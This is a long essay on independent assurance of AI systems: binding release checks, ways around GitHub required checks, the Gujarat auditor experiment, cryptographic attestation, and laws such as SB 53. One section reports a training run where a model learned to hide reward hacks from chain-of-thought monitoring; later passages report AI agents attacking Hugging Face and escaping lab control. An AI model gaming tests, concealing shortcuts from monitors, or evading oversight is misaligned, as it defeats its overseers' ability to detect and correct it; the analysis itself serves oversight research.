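Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, to offer a certification for AI systems. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. SOC 2 examinations are supposed to be independent too, so that description leaves open who hires the reviewer. If the AI company picks and pays the reviewer, the new certification will repeat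 the SOC 2 arrangement.

An insurer could still change the incentives. If AIUC has to pay claims when a certified system causes losses, it has a reason to choose strict reviewers and refuse bad applicants. That reason disappears if AIUC earns a fee for each certificate while somebody else covers the losses. It would then be in much the same position as TRUSTe, which also collected fees from the companies it certified.

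## Making a failed check stop a release

A strict reviewer is of little use if a company can ignore a bad verdict. *The Washington Post*'s testers failed most of the podcast scripts they examined, and the Post released the podcast anyway. For a failure to have consequences, an organisation has to decide what they will be before it sees the results.

### A procedure for blocking a release

Suppose the tax calculator now belongs to a company with a few dozen employees, which wants a failed test to stop a release. It could adopt six rules:

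1. The company writes down the threshold, 200 correct amounts out of 200, before anyone tests the new version.
2. Nothing goes out without a pass. A test that crashed, or that nobody ran, counts as a failure.
3. Only one named person outside the product team, here the head of finance, can override a failure.
4. That person records the reason where the rest of the company can read it.
5. Every override has an expiry date.
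6. The company reports how many failures it had and how many it overrode.

One Thursday, a new version gets three Canadian purchases wrong. A new tax rate takes effect in Texas on Monday, and the old version would then get every Texan purchase wrong. The head of finance overrides the failed test, writes down why, has the team put a warning on the Canadian page, and sets the override to expire in 14 days. This is a good decision, and a procedure without overrides would have done more harm than the bug. After 14 days the test blocks releases again, and the team has to fix the Canadian amounts or ask for another override.

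Without the expiry date, a decision about Texas could still be used to excuse wrong Canadian amounts a year later. The rule about who signs exists because the product team wants to meet its launch date. In *Press Gazette*'s Made by Humans, the editor who sees the warning about an article can also dismiss it. The rule is no guarantee, since a head of finance also wants the company to make money and may know little about the code, but people are presumably slower to approve somebody else's shortcut than their own.

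The company should report overrides as a share of failures, because that share determines how much a reader can learn from its badge. If 20 of its 1,000 releases fail the check and it overrides 10 of those failures, it can truthfully say that it overrode 1% of releases, even though it overrode half of its failures.

### Required checks on GitHub and the ways round them

Software teams can already automate much of this. GitHub's *Managing policies for code governance* describes an "Evaluate" mode, which records the actions that would have failed if a rule had been active. A team can use it to count the false alarms before they delay anyone's work, and then turn the rule on.

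A required check blocks a merge until it passes. To stop people from setting a check to "success" by hand, the team can name the app that must supply the result. GitHub then blocks the merge if the status came from any other source, according to its *About protected branches* page. Another setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it.

The biggest gap is that, by default, these restrictions don't apply to the project's administrators. The team can remove this exemption by ticking a box labelled "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". In a small project, the administrator may well be the lead developer, the person keenest to release.

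An administrator who can turn the setting on can also turn it off. *branch-protection-bot*, a free tool from a developer who uses the name benjefferies, temporarily switches it off and then restores it. Most people who use the tool probably just want an automated script to publish a new version number, which is harmless. But while the setting is off, an administrator can get past the required checks, and someone who looks at the settings an hour later will see a fully protected project.

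GitHub also offers two official ways around a rule, and they leave very different records. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes the standard bypass as a "break glass" action, which a person must choose explicitly and which shows up prominently in the audit records. The newer option, an exemption, "silently skips enforcement". GitHub recommends it for trusted software that makes many changes, such as a bot that migrates old projects. That is reasonable, because nobody would read thousands of identical bypass notices. But a company can exempt a team of people as easily as a bot. If it exempts the product team, the check no longer binds the people it was meant for, and there may be no overrides to count.

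The nearest thing to an expiry date is in a separate feature that stops developers from uploading passwords by mistake. A developer without bypass rights has to ask a reviewer for permission, and the request expires after seven days. This keeps old requests from piling up, but the tax company also needs the permission itself to expire.

Reporting the override rate has become easy. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) announces a dashboard that charts successes, failures and bypasses over time and shows which people bypass rules most often and which projects have the most bypasses. A manager can export the data and calculate the rate in a few minutes. The manager should also count every new exemption and every change to the protection settings, since either can have the same effect as an override.

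### Facebook's experience with Infer

A check can change what people do without blocking anything. Facebook looks for bugs in its apps with Infer, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers acted on almost none.

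The team then had Infer examine each proposed change and post comments while other developers were reviewing it. The share of problems that developers fixed rose from near zero to over 70%. The analysis and its rate of false alarms, which the team believed was under 20%, stayed the same.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A developer who gets a bug report about old code has to interrupt their current work and take time to remember how the old code works. During a review, they already have the relevant code in mind. It can also be hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, since they may have left the company, whereas for a bug in a new change it is usually the change's author.

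The timing was probably the main cause, but the reports also now went to whoever had just written the code. And by default, Infer comments only on problems that a change introduces, so developers no longer got reports of old bugs in an app that people were already using. A developer can reasonably think that a bug nobody has complained about isn't urgent. The near-zero figure comes from only 20 to 30 reports, but a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to be explained by the small sample. By 2019, developers had resolved more than 100,000 problems that Infer had reported.

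These were comments that a developer could read and choose not to act on, so an advisory check can work very well if the result arrives while the work is still in progress.

### When most warnings are wrong

Facebook's developers had good reason to take comments seriously, since at least four in five were right. That accuracy is hard to achieve when checking for rare errors.

Suppose a newspaper runs an automated check on 1,000 articles, 20 of which contain a serious error. The check catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other articles. It therefore flags 16 articles with a serious error and 98 without one, so only 14% of its flags are correct, even though the check sounds quite accurate.

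An editor who investigates each flag for 15 minutes will spend more than 28 hours to find 16 errors. There is a 22% chance that the first ten flags will all be false. After that, most people would start skimming the warnings and then dismissing them, and the dismissals would be correct 86% of the time. If the check is binding, the editor will ask for permission to override it, do so constantly, and stop reading the flags before reaching one that matters. Developers of analysis tools at Google recognize this problem and count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the programmer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct.

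The newspaper could add a second check and block only the articles that both checks flag. If the second check is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will confirm about 13 of the real errors and 10 of the false alarms. An editor will then find an error in more than half of the blocked articles, which is enough to keep them reading those articles. However, three more errors will get through than with the first check alone.

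This depends on the two checks making different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose the newspaper runs both checks on one model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An article that the first check flags wrongly then has a 55% chance of a second wrong flag, instead of 10%.

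The newspaper could also apply the binding check only where errors are common. Suppose editors can pick out 100 risky articles, such as those with anonymous sources or accusations of crime, and ten of these have a serious error. The original check will flag eight of the ten and nine of the other 90, so nearly half of its flags will be correct.

| Articles the newspaper blocks | Flags | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are real | Serious errors not blocked |
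|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that the first check flags | 114 | 16 | 14% | 4 |
| Those that two unrelated checks flag | 23 | 13 | 57% | 7 |
| Those that two checks on the same model flag | 68 | 14 | 21% | 6 |
| Flagged articles among the 100 riskiest | 17 | 8 | 47% | 12 |

Under triage, the newspaper can still show the other flags to the reporter as comments, as Facebook does with Infer, and let the reporter publish without asking anyone. The last column makes triage look bad partly because it leaves out any errors the reporter fixes after reading those comments. The figure of four errors in the first row is also right only if the editor still reads the flags.

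Facebook sorts its warnings in a similar way, tolerating more false alarms about security holes than about crashes because a missed hole can do more damage. It sends possible security problems in new code to an on-call security engineer, whose job includes looking at warnings that may turn out to be false.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Accurate warnings don't help if the person who runs the check has a reason to report a pass. The best evidence on how to change that incentive comes from plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they choose and pay. The auditors measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

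The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

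Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them in a treatment group. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
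- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the control group, where the ordinary audit system applied. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

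Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported violations more often at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it. Who paid the auditors seems to have mattered much more than their character, so assigning auditors didn't work simply by attracting more honest people.

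Six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was also lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution can fall substantially without reaching the limit. On a common measure of organic waste in water, the average reading at plants without further treatment was 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams, which would leave the average well above the limit.

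The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the control group inflate it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11. They also tested the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

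### What carries over to AI evaluation

In most outside audits of algorithms, the company being audited pays the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* ranks auditors by independence. The lowest rank is a company that reviews itself, the middle is a separate organisation that the company pays, and the highest is an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has an enforceable right of access. The paper places most third-party algorithmic audits in the middle rank.

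*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. It also proposes an oversight board that could discipline auditors, make companies change them regularly, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more cautious, proposing standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods. It calls for more work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

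The evidence from Gujarat favors the bolder version. Gujarat already had compulsory auditor rotation and a threat to strike off dishonest firms, yet 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. Rules of conduct seem to do little when the company that wants a pass chooses and pays the auditor. The experiment did not test disclosure, though, which might help in a market where buyers read what companies disclose.

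AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in two important ways. Engineers who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large gap is evidence of cheating. But honest evaluators can get very different scores from the same AI model if one gives it better tools or more attempts, so a bonus for agreeing with the re-check could reward them for copying one another's methods. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms. If only three organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, assigning one at random doesn't change much, and all three may hope to work for the developer later.

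Auditors also need access to the models they audit. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. AI developers, however, decide who can examine their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator isn't meaningfully independent if the developer can deny them access.

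The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, who then reduced their pollution the most. An honest report on an AI model would need to have some comparable consequence.

The re-checks are the easiest part to copy. After the results are in, a developer could let a second evaluator choose a random fifth of the tests and run them again. If the first evaluator had skewed ten results, the second would have an 89% chance of re-running at least one of them. This wouldn't require a new law or many auditors, but the developer would have to keep the exact model version and settings from the first run.

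### Whether binding checks invite gaming

Critics of binding checks often argue that they invite gaming, and the Gujarat audits support that argument. Auditors wrote down so many numbers just below the limit only because the limit mattered. A test that can delay a product will pressure everyone involved to find a way to pass it.

The argument is more worrying for AI models, because a developer can train a model to pass the check. For example, a model that has to write a program that passes a set of tests could solve the problem properly, or it could write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. This shortcut is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention a shortcut there, so developers can read the reasoning to catch it.

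Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally penalised shortcuts mentioned in the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut and its reward, or keep the reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Training therefore favoured leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

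If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Most hacks were still mentioned, but with much less of the language that would have revealed them. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was only one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a model that Google trains for longer.

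In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the general rule that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the signal used to detect misbehavior. The drawback is that a developer who sees a model planning a shortcut has to leave the plan unpunished, but punishing it may soon make such plans impossible to see.

A binding check on release doesn't break this rule, because it happens after training and doesn't change the model. A training penalty adjusts the model repeatedly, and each adjustment reinforces whatever avoided the penalty last time. If Google had used the same signs of hacking only to decide whether to release a model, those signs would have remained a usable warning.

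Developers learn from a blocked release, and by repeatedly revising the model and retrying, they can gradually train it to pass the check. Suppose a bad model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes a small change after each failure and tries again, the chance that at least one of five such models passes is 67%, even if none of the changes helped. A developer should therefore report how many attempts it made and keep some test questions from the people who make the repairs. After a failure, the developer can find and fix the training tasks that rewarded the shortcut, then test the new model on questions that nobody used during the repairs.

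### Changing the threshold

When a check can stop a release, the easiest way to get past it is often to move the threshold. xAI dropped its 50% limit for lying on the MASK test about seven months after one of its models scored 49%.

False alarms are a good reason to loosen some thresholds. Suppose the newspaper makes its check less sensitive, so that it catches only 60% of serious errors but wrongly flags just 2% of the other articles. It then raises about 32 flags, of which 12 are real, or 38%, up from 14%. An editor who reads all 32 flags will find more errors than one who ignores all 114.

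The newspaper should base this change on old articles, before it knows which new ones the change will let through. An editor who loosens the check on the afternoon it blocks the front-page story is overriding it and should have to follow the override rules. The same person outside the product team should approve changes to the threshold, and the new threshold should apply only to later articles.

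A company can also keep the threshold but decide that it doesn't apply, for instance by calling the product a beta, as the Post did. A looser limit is fine for an experiment, such as allowing 10% of scripts to fail instead of 1%, but the company has to choose it before seeing the results.

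## Disclosure that outsiders can test, and penalties for false badges

Rules about thresholds and overrides protect the public only if outsiders can find out whether the company followed them. Listeners learned about *The Washington Post*'s failed podcast scripts from a reporter, not from the Post. A better badge would have shown them the result, with enough detail for a sceptic to test it.

### One badge in short and in full

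Suppose a bank has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees. The bank's website carries the badge "Independently tested for accuracy", and every word of it is true. Here is the same badge in full:

| Item | Full badge |
|---|---|
| Version | Chatbot 3.1, with the bank's standard instructions |
| Check | Software scores the answers to 1,000 new customer questions. It catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 1% of correct ones. |
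| Threshold | At most 30 flagged answers, set on 2 March |
| Verdict | Fail, with 34 flagged |
| All runs | 14 April: 61 flagged. 28 April: 44. 5 May: 34. |
| Override | Head of compliance, 6 May. Version 3.0 quotes last year's fees. |
| Tester | An outside firm that the bank chose and paid |
| Expiry | 20 May, or earlier if the bank changes the model or its instructions |

A reader can use the software's error rates to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. If 27 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the software would catch about 24 of them and wrongly flag about 10 correct ones, for a total of 34 flagged answers. So roughly 27 answers in 1,000 are wrong. A customer might accept that rate for a question about a replacement card but not for one about a mortgage.

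The list of runs shows whether the bank retried until it got lucky. A version that averages 34 flags has a better than one in four chance of getting 30 or fewer on a fresh set of questions.

An expiry date alone is not enough, because the bank could replace the model the day after certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes.

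Few customers would read all eight rows, so the website could display "Failed accuracy test, 34 flags against a limit of 30, released under an override until 20 May" and link to the rest. A journalist or competitor who follows the link can warn customers.

The bank could lie in every row, but a specific lie such as "34 flagged on 5 May" is easier to expose because the testing firm's records could contradict it. Hardly any evidence could contradict a claim as vague as "tested for accuracy".

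### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI models. It suggests that every evaluation report explain who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The report should also justify the choices made and state the assumptions and limitations. An audit card covers the circumstances of any evaluation, while the STREAM checklist concentrates on the details of chemical and biological tests.

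Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025 to find out how much of this developers and outside evaluators already publish. A report got 2 points for covering an item thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they did it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. Only three reports mentioned selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and these mentions were mostly about the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the auditors. No report explained what would make its findings out of date.

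These scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and gives a reason. The three-point scale is crude, and the reports are old by the standards of AI. Still, the results are hard to explain by secrecy or cost. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so the company could disclose far more when it chose to.

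Governments and companies hadn't asked for much disclosure either. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two called for disclosure of the auditors' access.

An audit card describes the test and the tester. A badge also needs to state the decision that followed, because a manager can override even a superb evaluation. Staufer and colleagues accept that a card doesn't make its contents true and that someone still has to verify them.

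### Signatures, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can do part of that verification. The simplest tool is a signed attestation, a statement by an identified party that a check was run and gave a stated result. The testing firm writes down the test, the score and the model's fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the model's file. Changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. The firm then signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the firm signed exactly those words.

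The signature is useful because the firm can't later deny making the claim or blame somebody else for it, but the signature doesn't prove that the firm ran the test.

Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the firm. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the questions into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps other programs out. The benchmark runs there, the hardware certifies what ran and what came out, and the result goes into a public registry. Users can then verify that the model they are using passed. This works without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the questions.

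The researchers built a prototype and ran it on Llama-3.1, an older model from Meta. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware for evaluations, but as of January 2026 they had done so only on small systems that weren't in public use. The method still requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have broken this kind of protection before.

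A zero-knowledge proof convinces a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no special chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the general method. For a model evaluation, the public information x would include the model's fingerprint, the test questions and the claimed score. The secret information w would be the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer translates the calculation into a circuit C made of basic arithmetic, built so that C(x, w) = 0 only if a model with that fingerprint and those weights gets that score. One program uses x and w to produce a proof. A second program, given x but not w, accepts or rejects the proof.

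*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a range of real models. A customer could confirm that a company's private model had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score without seeing the model or repeating the test. The main practical obstacle, especially for large models, is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The test inputs are also public in this version, so a developer could train the model on them first and then produce a valid proof of its excellent score.

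None of these methods can show that the test was the right one. xAI could have flawlessly proved Grok 4.1's 49% dishonesty rate, and the 50% limit would have been just as weak. The methods also don't reveal unpublished runs, so a company that tests ten versions can prove the best score and withhold the other nine. To prevent this, the company would have to register each run in a public log before starting it, so that outsiders could see if a result was missing.

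### Public logs of website certificates

The web already has logs of this kind for the certificates behind the browser padlock. Dozens of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue a certificate for almost any website. In 2011 intruders broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Someone then used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browsers accepted the certificate, and Google had no public list of issued certificates to check.

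Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in response to such attacks, created that list. It works in four steps:

1. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority submits it to public logs run by several organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The browser looks for these promises and rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome has required this for certificates issued since the end of April 2018.
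4. Anyone can search the logs, so a website's owner can watch for certificates they never requested.

A log's operator can't secretly delete an embarrassing entry. The log combines the fingerprints of its certificates in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing or deleting any old entry changes that final fingerprint. Checking also takes little computation, because proving that one certificate is among a billion requires only about 30 fingerprints.

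In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that a subsidiary of Symantec, a large certificate authority, had issued without permission during testing. Symantec at first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec's next count added over 2,600. After further problems emerged in 2017, Chrome phased out its trust in Symantec's existing certificates, and Symantec sold the business. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, after years of compliance failures.

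Symantec couldn't avoid a penalty by arguing, because outsiders had the evidence and the browser makers could act on it without anyone's permission. A certificate that Chrome rejects is almost worthless, which also gives a few browser makers, Google above all, enormous power over other companies. The logs help only those who check them, and a small shop probably won't.

AI badges have no equivalent of the browser yet. A cloud company or a government purchasing office could fill that role by refusing any model whose safety claims are not recorded in a public log.

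### Proofs that anyone can rerun

Computer-checked mathematics allows an even stricter test. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. Nobody can override the result, as a manager might elsewhere. Readers don't have to trust the author, because they can download the file and run the checker again.

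A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author claims. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a tax calculator never refunds more than the customer paid, and writes this in Lean as "price − refund ≥ 0", using the natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so a price of 5 minus a refund of 8 equals 0, and the statement is true for every refund. The checker will correctly accept the proof, but the proof doesn't show that refunds are limited to what the customer paid.

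Checking the statement and its definitions is much less work than checking the whole proof, since they may take up a page and the proof thousands. The reader should also run the one command that lists the proof's assumptions, because Lean lets an author mark a step as unproved and continue.

AI evaluations are harder to rerun. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a public test on a model whose weights are public. For a private model, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses, and on the law if the disclosure is false.

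### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which makes their published promises legally binding. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, they must also publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason, and must not misstate their compliance with the framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For the smallest company covered by the strictest rules, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

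The same analysis describes an exemption for statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Without it, companies would have a strong reason to publish as little as possible. But the exemption also helps a company that interprets an unclear rule in its own favour, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The law keeps a lot out of public view. Large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the bill's digest, posted by the law firm Sidley. From January 2027 the state's emergency office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to use it to test a particular company's claims. Officials can test those claims,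 and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this division of labour. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and has government verify their claims.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The law's first big test was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the law did not cover, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

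### Laws against deceptive claims

General consumer law can apply to a false safety claim without any special rule about AI. The FTC enforces it federally, as it did against TRUSTe and accessiBe. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can negotiate a payment, as it did in both cases. It can also obtain an order, and each later breach of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

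California used its own version in November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies after assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

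No court has ruled on these allegations, but the suit shows how a specific assurance can become a liability. Records can contradict a claim of "constant oversight," and a company that missed a two-and-a-half-day attack will have trouble defending it. Those records can be hard to get. Bonta had served a subpoena in September, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

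Civil penalties under the unfair competition law are up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counts every customer the statements misled. Only public lawyers can seek these penalties, but private parties can ask a court to stop the conduct. Four advocacy groups did so in the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups may have trouble getting their case heard, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the conduct.

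### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with them. A developer that signs the code can use it as evidence of compliance, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance in some other way.

The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. Outsiders can also take part through channels for public complaints, for businesses that build on a developer's model, and for whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,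 a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. No fine is publicly known. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can't examine every model closely. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

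### Auditors with graded levels of assurance

Specialist auditors could do some of the checks that regulators have no time for. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at the auditing research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each corresponding to a different depth of access and degree of confidence.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
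|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system from the outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered chips |
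| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

A level measures how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that the safeguards are terrible. Readers would therefore learn as little from an "AAL-2 audited" badge as from "tested for accuracy" unless the badge came with the auditor's conclusion.

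Developers may object to this access because an auditor could leak a model or carry ideas to a competitor that it also audits. The paper suggests borrowing a practice from company mergers, where separate teams see confidential material under strict controls, and having auditors work on the developer's premises or devices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. That seems right, since otherwise a company could get a better report by showing less.

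Cost is a weaker objection. The estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million is a small expense for any company with revenue above $500 million. Because $1 million is also the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation, a company that skipped a promised audit might lose no more than it saved. Skilled people are harder to find than money, and a smaller developer would struggle to find both.

Capture is a more serious objection, because the Gujarat audits suggest that auditors go easy on whoever chooses and pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires payment from a source other than the developer only at AAL-3, so the developer could still pay its own auditor at the two levels the paper recommends now. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. The paper would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but others on the team could keep theirs if they disclosed them.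 Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could be paid for such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The paper proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

California may go further. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that state legislators want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors on site every day would notice changes that a yearly visit misses, but they might also come to think like the employees they work beside.

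### Disclosure without a threshold or a penalty

Disclosure is useful even when nobody can punish a bad result. Simula could criticise Anthropic's summary of its system card because Anthropic had published the unflattering figures further down. Disclosure also lets buyers compare products and researchers find errors that the company missed.

Disclosure works badly when the companies with the worst results can stay silent, as employers could under New York City's Local Law 144. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because a browser treats a missing entry as a failure.

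Penalties and disclosure also depend on each other. Suppose a false badge brings a company $5 million in extra profit. A $1 million fine won't deter the company even if exposure is certain, and a $30 million fine will deter it only if it expects more than a one in six chance of paying. If regulators working alone would catch 5% of false badges, the expected value of the larger fine is $1.5 million, and the company still comes out ahead. If a detailed public record lets outsiders raise that rate to 25%, the expected fine is $7.5 million, which exceeds the extra profit. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty, but only if somebody discovers the lie.

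Punishing false statements also makes vague statements safer. A company that promises only to use its overall judgment, as xAI now does, has made almost no promise that a court could find it had broken. Laws that penalise broken promises therefore need to require companies to make some specific ones.

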